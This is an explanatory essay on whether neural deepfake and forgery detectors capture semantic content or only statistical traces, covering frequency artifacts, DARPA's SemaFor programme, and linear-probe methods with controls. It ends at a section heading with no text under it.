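# Whether Neural Forgery Detectors Capture Semantic Content, and How Explanations Could Test It

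## How neural forgery detectors work and why they are called statistical

A neural forgery detector is a neural network that takes an image, video or sound recording and returns a score for how likely it is to be fake. Fake media includes both altered recordings, such as a video with one person's face pasted over another's, and media generated entirely by software. Most detectors are trained on examples labeled only as real or fake, with no information about what distinguishes the fakes. Researchers and funders often call these detectors statistical, meaning that they respond to faint regularities in the pixels and not to what the picture shows. That description is based partly on experiments and partly on an assumption about what a network would learn.

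### Training and scoring

Training a detector requires labelled examples. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) ran automatic face-editing software on 1,000 real YouTube videos to build the collection that most work on faces still uses. *DBCF* (2026), a recent detector paper, reports training on a version with 4,000 manipulated videos from four techniques.

The network passes each frame through a stack of layers. Every layer turns the numbers from the layer before it into a new vector of activations, which is the network's representation of the image at that layer, and the last layer turns the final representation into a probability *p* that the frame is fake. Write *y* = 1 for a fake and *y* = 0 for a real frame. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is then

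−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is close to zero when the network confidently gives the right label and large when it confidently gives the wrong one. An optimiser adjusts the weights a little to lower this number, then repeats the step over many thousands of frames. Nothing in the formula mentions faces, lighting or noise. If every fake in the training set happened to show a green wall, the green wall would lower the loss very nicely. Researchers use the word shortcut for a cue like that, one that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task was meant to teach.

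Most detectors start from a network already trained on another task. Rössler and colleagues took Xception, which had learned to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its last layer with two outputs. Many newer detectors start from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text; *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports a training set of 400 million image–text pairs. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) attached a linear classifier to the 1,024 numbers that CLIP computes for a face and retrained only 0.03% of the network's parameters. Their detector, GenD, judges a video by scoring 32 frames separately and averaging the results.

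The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random fake above a random real item, so 50% is chance. A detector usually does very well on held-out videos from its own training collection, but datasets that other people made with other software are harder. Three variants of GenD average between 98.0% and 98.9% on FaceForensics++ and a little over 91% across 14 unseen datasets, and all three fall below 80% on one of them. Xception does worse, averaging 76.6% on five unseen datasets in *Detecting Deepfakes with Multivariate Soft Blending and CLIP-based Image-Text Alignment* (2026), although that result is for single frames rather than whole videos.

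*Unveiling Deepfakes* (2026) attributes such drops to detectors overfitting to the particular artifacts of their training set. This is plausible, but the drop alone does not show what a detector overfitted to, which could be one program's noise pattern or the people and rooms in the training videos.

Yermakov and colleagues built 20 training sets in which every fake was paired with the real video it came from, and 20 of the same size in which no fake had its real counterpart. Detectors trained on the paired sets scored higher on validation data from other datasets. The researchers' explanation is that the real and fake videos in a pair share the same background, so the network has little to distinguish them by except the traces of the edit. The result is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment measured how well detectors generalise and did not examine what image information they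 use.

### Pasted faces and generated images

The two main kinds of fake give a detector different evidence. A classic face swap uses two autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. They share an encoder but have a separate decoder for each person. The software encodes the face in the target video, rebuilds it with the other person's decoder and blends the result into the original frame. The resulting frame combines a face produced by a decoder with hair and background recorded by a camera, with a seam between them.

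A wholly generated image contains no camera pixels. Older generators are mostly generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to fool a second network that separates their output from real images. Diffusion models, which are now more common, start from noise and remove it step by step. Latent diffusion models do this in a compressed space and use a decoder to produce the pixels. Because a single process produces the whole image, there is no boundary between real and altered regions to detect. Any evidence that the image is fake must either run through all of it or lie in what it depicts. Current benchmarks mix wholly generated images with other kinds of forgery. DF40, which *DBCF* uses for testing, spans 40 techniques, including face swaps, full-face synthesis and reenactment, which transfers one person's expressions to another person's face.

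### Traces

A trace is a low-level statistical regularity that a generator, camera or editing step leaves in an image and that does not depend on what the image depicts. The best-understood example comes from upsampling, in which a generator enlarges small grids of numbers, usually by a factor of two at a time, until they reach full image size. In *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) worked out how this changes an image's frequency spectrum, the breakdown of the image into coarse and fine patterns.

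Take a row of *N* numbers with spectrum *X*(*k*). A common upsampler first inserts a zero after each number, which gives a row of length 2*N* with a new spectrum *X*′(*k*). The zeros contribute nothing to the sums that define the spectrum, and the terms that remain repeat with period *N*, so

*X*′(*k*) = *X*(*k*) for *k* < *N*, and *X*′(*k*) = *X*(*k* − *N*) for *k* ≥ *N*.

The enlarged row therefore has a duplicate of its spectrum in the frequency range that should contain fine detail. The generator then applies a filter that should remove the duplicate. In many GANs, however, its weights are learned during training, and nothing guarantees that the filter will remove high frequencies. Whatever remains of the duplicate appears as a faint checkerboard in the image and as bright spots at fixed positions in the spectrum. The architecture determines these positions, regardless of whether the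 image shows a face or a horse.

Later work supports the mechanism but also complicates it. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) reports that when StyleGAN was trained on bedroom photographs with three upsampling methods, the artifacts weakened as the smoothing filter grew. Diffusion models also leave regular patterns, which *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) describes as similar to those of GANs in nature and arguably in origin. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that changing the last upsampling step can largely remove one known artifact, but an upturn at the extreme end of the spectrum persists across many generators. The paper links this upturn to the nonlinear functions inside the generators. Some traces are very specific. In an example from *Déjà VAE* (2026), an image from the generator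 SDXL 1.0 barely changes when that generator's own autoencoder copies it, but changes three times as much when version 0.9 of the same autoencoder does.

The detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) shows how reliance on such a trace might appear in test results. It reaches an AUROC of at least 99.9% on every latent diffusion model in one test panel, but only 85.6% on a model that produces pixels directly, without the kind of decoder latent diffusion models use. The paper suggests that the detector may be picking up the decoder's upsampling fingerprint, but cautions that the pattern has exceptions, since the detector also catches two GANs that have no such decoder.

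Mismatches in noise and compression are a second kind of trace, and they matter most for pasted material. A camera's sensor, internal processing and file compression leave patterns that differ between camera models. A part pasted in from another photograph brings that photograph's patterns with it, and may also show signs of having gone through JPEG compression more often than its surroundings. An algorithm can compare the patterns patch by patch without any information about what the patches depict.

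An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a detector can classify most images correctly from traces alone. They trained a classifier only on real photographs of horses and fake ones that a GAN had made from photographs of zebras. They gave it the strength of each frequency without the phase, which holds most of the information about where things are. The classifier averaged 92.9% accuracy over 14 categories that included oranges, street scenes and paintings by Van Gogh, while one given the ordinary pixels averaged 81.2%.

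In a variant, the "fakes" were copies of the same real horse photographs, passed through a simulated generator. The classifier could not use content to separate real from fake, because both sets showed the same pictures, and it averaged 94.0%. However, the horse-trained spectrum classifier stayed at chance on satellite images, and one trained on apples averaged only 57.1%, which the researchers attributed to heavy compression of the original apple photographs. Traces are independent of content in principle, but the two can be correlated in a real dataset.

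The finding has held up for newer generators. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that current detectors respond largely to a trace that the decoder spreads over the entire image. They also found that a detector will usually flag as fake a real photograph that has only been passed through the autoencoder. Together, these findings show that traces are enough to produce a good score, but not that a detector with full access to the pixels uses nothing else.

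Tests on compressed video give a small reason to doubt that these detectors are purely statistical. Rössler and colleagues tested one network whose first layer was designed to suppress content. Its accuracy fell from 99.2% on uncompressed video to 70.0% on heavily compressed video, while Xception's fell from 99.4% to 85.5% and people's from 72% to 61%. The researchers attribute Xception's advantage to its larger capacity and its earlier training on photographs of objects. Perhaps features for recognising objects help when compression has removed the finer traces, but the two networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that.

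### Content as a nuisance

Several designers went further and treated content as something to remove. Tarasiou and Zafeiriou (2019), in *Extracting deep local features to detect manipulated images of human faces*, assumed that real and manipulated faces do not differ in their high-level semantics, and designed a small network around local features. Ghosh, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *To Beta or Not to Beta*, formulated the idea mathematically. They argued that skilled forgers hide their edits behind the objects in a scene, so attending to objects helps little.

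Their method, InfoPrint, learns to name the camera model from a patch of 49 by 49 pixels. Call the patch *X*, the camera model *Y* and the network's representation *Z*. Training aims to maximise

*I*(*Z*, *Y*) − *β* *I*(*Z*, *X*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards a representation that identifies the camera. The second charges a price, *β*, for everything the representation retains about the patch. Since a scene has no obvious connection with the camera that photographed it, information about the scene costs something and earns nothing, and the network should drop it. Engineers call this an information bottleneck, and they normally use one to discard noise and keep meaning. Ghosh and colleagues did the reverse.

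To find a pasted region, InfoPrint computes *Z* across a picture and sorts the patches into two groups. On a benchmark of 100 spliced images, it located the altered pixels with an AUROC of 92%, compared with 87% for a similar network without the information penalty. It always finds two groups, even in an untouched photograph, so it can locate a forgery but not determine whether a picture contains one.

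In *SAFL-Net* (2023), Sun, Jiang and colleagues argued that relying on semantic content makes detectors generalise poorly. If most edits in a training set affect people, a detector learns to associate people with tampering and falsely flags people who haven't been edited. To prevent this, they used a second network, trained to divide images into objects, as a reference for semantic features. During training, the detector is penalised when its own features resemble the reference. Another loss term pulls the features of tampered patches together and pushes them away from those of untouched patches with similar content. Adding both terms raised the pixel-level AUROC from 81.9% to 90.9% on one dataset the network had not trained on, and from 95.5% to 96.9% on another.

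These gains are evidence that content had been getting into the features and hurting performance. It is less certain that the remedy removed the content. The first penalty, as Sun and colleagues write it, is lowest when the two feature vectors point in exactly opposite directions, and a reversed vector carries the same information as the original. Still, the need for a remedy is evidence against the idea that a detector trained on labels ignores content by default.

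### Statistical fingerprints and semantic errors

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, did much to popularise the contrast between statistics and meaning. DARPA's *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019) announced the Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) programme, arguing that purely statistical methods could not keep up with the tools for making fakes. In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, Turek (2019), the programme's manager, told prospective bidders that "State of the Art Detection is Statistically Based, Narrow, or Both". His example for images was a network that detects noise fingerprints.

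DARPA's *SemaFor* page distinguishes semantic errors from "statistical fingerprints", which a forger can often defeat with modest extra resources. Its standard example of a semantic error is a GAN-generated face with mismatched earrings. Each earring may be flawless in its pixels, so detecting the error requires recognizing that both are on the same head and expecting them to match. The mismatch doesn't prove forgery, since some people do wear odd earrings. DARPA saw an advantage for the defender, who needs to find only one or a few mistakes, while the forger has to get every such detail right. Turek's slides extend the idea across media with an example in which a news text reports a "violent group" at the US Capitol, while the accompanying recording has a speaker welcoming a cheering crowd on a beautiful spring day.

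SemaFor ended in September 2024. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) says the agency was by then moving the resulting tools into government and commercial use, and that the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, would take over the programme's open competition. DARPA still considered purely statistical detection inadequate, describing it as "now insufficient" in its 2025 budget request, which is quoted in Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

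DARPA distinguishes statistical from semantic detectors by what their designers set out to look for. A network trained only on real and fake labels counts as statistical because nobody gave it a rule about semantic details such as earrings. But its loss function doesn't prevent it from using such details, and many of these networks were first trained on objects or captions. A detector classed as statistical may therefore still capture what an image depicts.

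## What it means for a detector to capture semantic content

The claim that a detector captures what an image depicts can mean three things. The weakest is that the detector encodes content, so that someone could recover from its internal states something the image shows, such as whether a person wears glasses. A stronger meaning is that the detector uses content, so that changing only what the image shows would change the verdict. The strongest is that the detector recognises semantic inconsistency, giving an image a higher fake score because the things in it are inconsistent with each other or with the real world.

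Suppose, following DARPA's example of mismatched earrings, that a portrait shows two earrings, each either a gold hoop or a pearl stud. The detector encodes the earrings if a simple classifier can predict their type from its representation. It uses them if swapping both hoops for studs changes its score, which could happen just because pearl studs were common among the fakes in its training set. It recognises the mismatch only if one hoop and one stud score higher than either matching pair. A factorial test, which varies the two earrings separately, can isolate this pattern.

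A detector that recognises the mismatch must use the earrings, and a detector that uses them must encode them in some form, because its score depends on the picture only through its representation. But a detector can encode the earrings without using them, or use them without recognising the mismatch.

A detector can encode a property without using it to reach a verdict. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, searched an Xception detector trained on FaceForensics++ for concept directions, which are directions in representation space that seem to stand for properties people can name. One direction, which they called "real-mouth", was active in 89% of the genuine test images but only 7% of those made with the DeepFakes program, so someone reading the detector's internal states could use it to help tell real from fake. The detector itself barely used it. The sensitivity of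 its "real" output to this direction was 0.09, compared with 0.99 for a neighbouring direction called "real-nose-mouth". The detector may still have used information about mouths through that neighbouring direction, so the result does not show that it ignored mouths.

A detector can also use content without recognising that anything is wrong with it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, trained a classifier on real images of cats and generated images of dogs, then tested it with the animals swapped. Its performance dropped sharply. The fakes still carried traces of generation, so the kind of animal must have been influencing the verdict, even though there is nothing inconsistent about an image showing a dog.

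The claim that a detector encodes some content is the hardest of the three to refute. If a linear probe fails, the content may still be there in a form that only a more complex classifier can read. The claim is also trivially true of the input layer, since the pixels contain everything the picture shows. A falsifiable version must specify the content, the layer, the type of classifier and a baseline for comparison, such as the same classifier on an untrained network. The claim that a detector uses some content fails if varying that content widely, with the traces held fixed, doesn't change the score. This is difficult to test because most editing tools leave traces of their own. The claim that a detector recognizes inconsistency fails if coherent and incoherent pictures, made from the same parts by the same process, get the same scores.

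### The argument from training

The usual case against all three claims rests on how detectors learn. *Beyond Semantic Priors* (2026) expresses the view behind it, describing up-sampling artifacts, high-frequency anomalies and generator fingerprints as "inherently non-semantic" and asking whether an encoder built for meaning, such as CLIP, can represent them at all. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

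1. The detector receives only pixels and a real/fake label.
2. Traces are enough to predict the label.
3. Training favours the easiest cue that is enough.
4. Therefore the detector captures no content.

The fact that forensic training supplies only pixels and a label does not show that a detector cannot capture semantic content. A network that learns to recognise dogs also receives only pixels and labels, and nobody concludes that it cannot represent dogs. The label determines which answers count as right, but the network may learn any features that help it reach them.

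Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, found a small example of this. Most cameras record one colour at each pixel, and a demosaicing algorithm fills in the other two. Two neural networks not explicitly trained to distinguish these algorithms could sometimes locate a region where the algorithm changed. They scored between 0.05 and 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, far below the 0.5 of a specialised method. This ability is weak and concerns a processing trace rather than semantic content, but the networks learned it without explicit training. The premise also leaves out any earlier training on objects or captions.

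Whether a detector can locate forgeries from traces alone depends on the kind of trace. Bammey and colleagues designed their test so that traces were the only evidence available. They took 1,000 raw photographs, processed each one twice with different noise, demosaicing or compression settings, and merged the two versions, so that the forged picture depicts exactly what the original did. A specialised method scored about 0.8 on the same scale at locating regions with a shifted JPEG grid. General-purpose neural tools never scored above 0.25 on any of the six datasets. The best demosaicing method's score fell from 0.68 to 0.13 when the forgeries mixed several kinds of trace, partly because JPEG compression removes the fine detail it needs.

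One tool in this test scored 0.25 on mixed traces when the altered region coincided with an object, but only 0.14 when the outline came from an unrelated photograph. Bammey and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool's use of image content to draw the boundary of what it had detected. Content can thus help a detector outline an altered region even when it detects the alteration from traces.

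For generated images, the premise has stronger support. The horse and zebra experiment showed that a classifier could do well using frequency strengths alone. Nebioglu and colleagues report that even the performance of C2P-CLIP, which they class as a semantic detector, collapsed in a test designed to separate what the generator added from the effects of file processing. However, a detector may use other cues even when one is sufficient.

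The remaining premise is about ease. In *Semantic Contextualization of Face Forgery*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested thirteen detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The standard Xception detector had an AUROC of 99.7% on that dataset and 64.0% on altered expressions in a new one. They concluded that detectors rely heavily on features specific to the manipulations in their training data. This is what one would expect if training favors the easiest shortcut, although those features need not be traces.

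A toy model makes clearer what the premise implies. Suppose the final representation holds just two numbers, a trace strength *t* and a content feature *c*, and the detector computes

*p* = σ(*at* + *bc*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *a* and *b* are weights that training adjusts. With *y* = 1 for a fake, the slope of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to the content weight *b* is

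E[(*p* − *y*)*c*],

where E is the average over the training images. Training changes *b* only if this is not zero.

If *c* averages zero and is unrelated to both the label and the trace, the slope is zero at *b* = 0, so training does not push the detector to start using content. But *c* stays in the representation, because cross-entropy does not penalize information that has no effect on the verdict. The InfoPrint objective does penalize it, with weight *β*. The premise therefore limits what a detector uses, but not what it encodes.

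If *c* does correlate with the label, the slope is nonzero at the first step, when both weights are zero and *p* is one half for every image. Training then increases the weight on content as well as on the trace, and the push to increase the content weight fades only as the errors *p* − *y* shrink. Compression that weakens the traces leaves larger errors, which more weight on content can help reduce.

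Real networks are more complicated, since they also learn what to compute as *t* and *c*, and may lose unused information in later layers. Vanian and colleagues found some evidence of this loss. They took their concept directions from Xception's twelfth block because the layers after it tend to collapse towards a few dimensions. At the twelfth block, about 25 dimensions accounted for over 90% of the variation. A detector could therefore encode a good deal of content in its middle layers and much less near the output.

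How often content correlates with the label in practice is an empirical question. The cats and dogs example was artificial, but Sun and colleagues designed SAFL-Net because edits in real training sets tend to affect particular kinds of object. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) calls such correlations "semantic artifacts". They can come from the composition of the images or from how researchers collected and processed a dataset, and a detector may exploit them as it does a generator's traces. Content is then the easiest cue, so the premise about ease counts against the conclusion it was meant to support.

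The remaining argument is that if traces are strong and a picture's subject is unrelated to its label, the detector's verdict should depend mostly on traces. This does not imply that its representation contains no semantic content.

### From looking at the mouth to understanding mouths

An analyst who sees a heat map highlight the lips can easily but wrongly conclude that the detector understands mouths. Much face-editing software changes the mouth, so a detector that responds only to traces of editing will also respond there. Vanian and colleagues note that methods that highlight a region give limited insight into which cue led to the prediction.

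Their own "fake-mouth" direction has the same ambiguity. They named their directions partly by comparing where each was active with a map of facial regions, and partly by looking at the five images that activated it most. "Fake-mouth" best matched the lower lip, with an overlap of 0.07 (1 is a perfect match), although coarse activation maps probably keep such figures low. The direction was active in 82% of DeepFakes test images and 79% of Face2Face test images, but in only 13% of genuine ones. If it represented mouths, it should be active for nearly every face. It was also active in only 15% of images from NeuralTextures, which alters expressions too, so it does not represent altered mouths in general either.

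It more likely responds to something that two of the programs leave near the mouth. The name "fake-mouth" fits whether that is a smooth patch of texture, which would be a trace, or badly drawn teeth, which would be content.

Vanian and colleagues found separate directions for the nose, the eyes and the mouth, which suggests that the detector distinguishes the parts of a face, or at least the textures typical of them. This is some evidence that it encodes content, including information about mouths. A fuller representation of mouths would include how lips move in speech, and some detectors are designed to start with that information. Lip-Forensics, for example, builds on features learned for lipreading. In tests by Zou and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 76.8% on identity swaps but only 60.8% on altered ages, which they suggest may be because it relies on a single attribute of the face.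 A detector can therefore have real information about mouths and still miss a forgery that lies elsewhere.

### Rival meanings of "semantic"

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "statistical" and "semantic" as opposites. "Statistical" describes how a network learned, from regularities in many examples, while "semantic" describes what it represents. A network that has learned to recognise dogs from a million photographs is both. *AuthGuard* (2025) describes an encoder trained to capture both "commonsense and statistical artifacts". Adding training that matches images with text raised its AUROC from 98.4% to 98.7% on FaceForensics++ and from 75.2% to 76.3% on a harder dataset. The gains are small, but the two kinds of information did not conflict.

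The contrast that matters here is between traces and content, and even that is not perfectly clean. *OmniAID* (2025) writes a generated image as

*X* = *G*(*S*, *F*) + *ε*,

where *S* is the content, *F* the traces of the generator *G*, and *ε* later disturbances such as compression. It then divides *F* into artifacts that appear whatever the picture shows and anomalies that depend on the content. A checkerboard pattern across the whole image belongs to the former. A generator that smears fine texture only when it draws hair would produce the latter, and such a smear fits neither of the usual categories, because it depends on what the image depicts without making the scene impossible.

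DARPA's earlier Media Forensics programme, which Matt Turek also led, instead distinguished three levels of integrity. GovernmentCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* quotes his explanation. Digital integrity concerns whether the pixels are consistent. Physical integrity concerns whether the scene obeys the laws of physics, for example whether a moving boat leaves a realistic wake. Semantic integrity concerns whether outside information contradicts a claim about the picture. Turek's example was a network that learned to estimate temperature and humidity from photographs whose time and place could be matched to weather records.

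A wrong wake is a semantic inconsistency in the sense used here, although DARPA classed it as physical. In practice, the programme's levels had even less to do with content. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Digital, Semantic and Physical Analysis of Media Integrity* (2021), the final report of one team in the programme, lists methods for estimating the direction of light under physical integrity, but also a fingerprint of the software that compressed a JPEG file, which is a trace. The team's semantic work was a search through a million images for the originals from which a forger had taken material. The system ranked over 80% of these originals among its top candidates. Finding them provides useful evidence of forgery, but does not involve judging whether a scene makes sense.

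Zou and colleagues define face forgery in semantic terms. They count a computational method as a source of face forgery if it alters a face's semantic attributes (age, expression, gender, identity or pose) beyond the threshold at which people can see the difference. Making someone look older, for example, is forgery only if the change is visible. To find that threshold, they showed three people an original and an altered face for one second, varied the strength of the alteration, and took the strength at which people noticed a difference 75% of the time.

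This definition determines which images should be labeled "fake", but a detector may respond to something else when it applies the label. A real photograph that has only been passed through an autoencoder, with no visible change to the face, is not a forgery by this definition, yet Nebioglu and colleagues found that detectors usually flag such images.

Zou and colleagues also trained detectors to predict which attributes and facial regions had been altered. Compared with training on real/fake labels alone, this raised the Xception detector's AUROC from 69.1% to 82.2% on an unseen dataset of face swaps, but lowered it slightly on another unseen dataset, from 90.4% to 89.9%. The large gain is consistent with the detector learning about attributes. However, images in which the same program had altered the same attribute all received the same labels, so the network could have learned many of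 the labels by recognising traces left by the program. Several programs altered each attribute, which makes that strategy harder but does not rule it out.

Ye, He and Ding (2024), in *Decoupling Forgery Semantics for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, use "semantics" in almost the reverse sense, for something closer to traces than to content. Their "forgery semantics" are learned features that reveal manipulation, some common to many forging programs and some unique to one. They train a network to separate these features from what the picture shows, which they call "irrelevant content semantics" and want to discard. They base the final verdict only on the common features.

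The word "semantic" can also describe where a detector's features come from. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) says that detectors which attach a linear probe to CLIP exploit semantics. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that detectors built on large pretrained networks rely on low-level artifacts, which it defines as unrelated to the content of the image. Both statements could be true, because an encoder trained to represent meaning may also capture low-level artifacts, and a classifier attached to it may use mainly those.

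### Hard cases

A seam around the mouth is a trace of blending, but it looks like a semantic cue on a heat map because the highlighted area is shaped like a mouth. If the same seam around a patch of cheek or wall changes the detector's score equally, the detector is not using the mouth. If the score changes only when the seam surrounds a mouth, the detector is using some content, though it may only have learned that the fakes in its training data had seams there. Neither result would show that it recognises an inconsistency, since there may be nothing wrong with the mouth inside the seam.

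Unnatural colour is more ambiguous. Ye and colleagues warn that detectors can come to rely on colour textures specific to certain forging methods, and a slight green cast that one program always adds is a trace. But green skin is also strange in a way that green leaves are not. Applying the same cast to skin and to foliage could show which of these a detector responds to. A detector of traces should respond to both images, while one that responds only to skin must have some information about what the image shows. A genuine photograph of a face under green stage lights adds a further check, because the skin colour is consistent with the rest of the scene. A detector that flags the green face in daylight but accepts the one on stage would be doing something close to recognising inconsistency.

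A detector's verdict alone does not show whether it recognised a semantic inconsistency. For example, if a genuine photograph shows someone wearing mismatched earrings, a detector that labels it fake may have correctly recognised the mismatch even though its verdict is wrong. A detector that labels it genuine may have missed the mismatch, or may have recognised it but found stronger evidence that the image came from a camera.

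Bammey and colleagues object on principle to proving forgery from such oddities. They recall the scene in Brecht's play about Galileo in which a mathematician suggests that a telescope showing impossible stars must be unreliable. They argue that what a picture shows is "usually the purpose and not the means of a forgery", so proof has to come from traces. This is a persuasive argument against treating oddities as proof, but they can still be evidence. Odd earrings are a reason for suspicion to the extent that they are more common in generated faces than in real ones, though they become weaker evidence as generators improve.

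The last case is a flawless fake of an ordinary scene, such as a generated kitchen in which every shadow falls correctly. The image contains no inconsistency to recognise, so a detector that catches it must be using traces, or perhaps a correlation such as generated kitchens being unusually common in its training set. *Align, Don't Blend* (2025) describes this as a blind spot of semantic detectors, which miss such images even though pixel artifacts remain. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (2025) reports that some generators leave mainly faint traces while others make clear semantic errors. A detector's success on the kitchen therefore does not show whether it would notice an impossible shadow in another picture, and a benchmark made up of such kitchens could not test for that ability.

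## Reading content out of a detector's internal states

Researchers test whether a detector encodes particular content by trying to predict that content from the detector's activations. They usually use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen representations. Measuring a probe's accuracy is easier than knowing what to compare it with, and the best-known study to probe deepfake detectors for identity left out several of the comparisons it needed.

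### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a face detector encodes glasses. She freezes the detector, so that its weights can no longer change, and runs a few thousand faces through it, each labelled for whether the person wears glasses. For every face she stores *h*, its representation at one chosen layer. She then trains the probe, which computes

softmax(*Wh* + *b*).

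If *h* contains 2,048 numbers, *W* contains two rows of 2,048 weights, one for "glasses" and one for "no glasses", and *b* adds a constant to each row's result to give two scores. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, so scores of 1.2 and 0.2 become about 73% and 27%. Training adjusts *W* and *b* with the same cross-entropy loss that detectors use, but with glasses as the label. She then tests the probe on new faces, preferably of people who were not in the training data, because a probe tested on familiar people could succeed by memorising who wears glasses.

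She keeps the probe simple because a deep network trained on *h* could learn to detect the glasses from whatever pixel information remains, and its success would then be poor evidence about the detector. But even a linear probe learns something. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes with craftspeople rather than thermometers, because a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation it is given.

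The numbers below are invented. In each test half the faces wear glasses, so guessing scores 50%.

| Network that supplies *h* | Labels | People in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | Glasses | New | 84% |
| Trained detector | Shuffled across images | New | 50% |
| Same network, random weights | Glasses | New | 68% |
| Encoder before detector training | Glasses | New | 91% |
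| Trained detector | Glasses | Familiar | 93% |
| Trained detector | One random label per person | Familiar | 71% |

### What the controls rule out

Shuffling the labels destroys any connection between the faces and the labels, so accuracy on new faces should fall to 50%. If it came out at 60%, the test itself would be faulty, perhaps because one answer was more common than the other. A single shuffle can be lucky, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats it ten times and averages. For content that comes as a quantity, such as the angle of a head, the same paper uses

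1 − (probe's error ÷ error with shuffled labels),

which is 0 when the probe does no better than the shuffled version and 1 when it makes no errors.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to reveal memorisation by a probe. Shuffling labels across images cannot reveal it, because the shuffle leaves no pattern that would carry over to new items. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that could memorise that "walk" is a verb, even if the representation contained no grammar. The control task therefore gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

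For faces, each person gets a random label, as each word does in the text version. In the invented example, the probe scores 71% with the random labels on new frames of the same people and 93% with the real labels, so its selectivity is 22 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at labeling parts of speech, which is a reason to prefer linear probes.

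Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe built from prompts scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests had suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that a representation contributes nothing to a random task. The same difficulty arises with faces, because a representation that separates people well makes it easy to learn a random label for each person. If the content in question is identity itself, the control fails entirely, because a random label for each person is just another name for them.

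*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That may be right, but high selectivity doesn't show whether the encoding came from training. A network with random weights preserves much of the picture, and dark frames around the eyes survive most random filters. In the example, an untrained network already gives 68%, so only 16 of the detector's percentage points require training of any kind.

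Those 16 points need not come from training on forgeries, since most detectors start from a pretrained network. Here the encoder scored 91% before detector training, which then lost some of the information about glasses. The detector therefore encodes glasses, but it did not learn about them in order to catch fakes. Persona's *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) reports that frozen general-purpose image encoders, including CLIP, also leak the identity of the people in the images. Tests for forgery information should likewise include the encoder before detector training. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* fits linear classifiers to frozen encoders and finds that the separation between real and fake items in an encoder's space predicts how hard each generator is to detect.

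In a detector, the verdict itself is another confound. If glasses are more common among the real faces, a probe can score well by predicting "glasses" whenever the verdict is "real". *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict which internal states let a model recover an answer. Early states in a chain of reasoning do so more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position and removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes outperform this control by an average of 28 AUROC points in one model and 26 in the other. The equivalent control for glasses shuffles the labels among the real faces and, separately, among the fakes.

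### Semantics learned without semantic labels

Nobody gives a forgery detector labels for glasses or identity, but two studies of language models show that a network can learn comparable information from a task that doesn't explicitly include it.

Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, only to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet probes could recover the state of each square from its activations. Early linear probes did poorly, while nonlinear ones did well. Later work found that linear probes succeed if the labels describe a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels. Researchers also edited the activations to match a different board,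 and the predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on that board. This shows that the model used the board state as well as encoding it.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes a model trained to predict the next symbol in programs that navigate a small grid world. The model saw examples of the starting and final states of the grid but none of the states in between. A probe could read these intermediate states from the model's activations, more accurately as the model trained.

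A probe might predict a program's states even if the activations only record the program's text, because the probe itself could learn to execute the program. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean, for example by making "turn right" mean "turn left", and trained a new probe to predict the resulting states from the same activations. A probe that executes the program itself should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones. If the new probe does worse, the model must have partly interpreted the program under the original meanings.

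These precedents are only weak evidence about what detectors learn. Predicting legal moves is very hard without tracking the board, whereas a detector can often identify forgeries from traces alone.

### Identity leakage in face detectors

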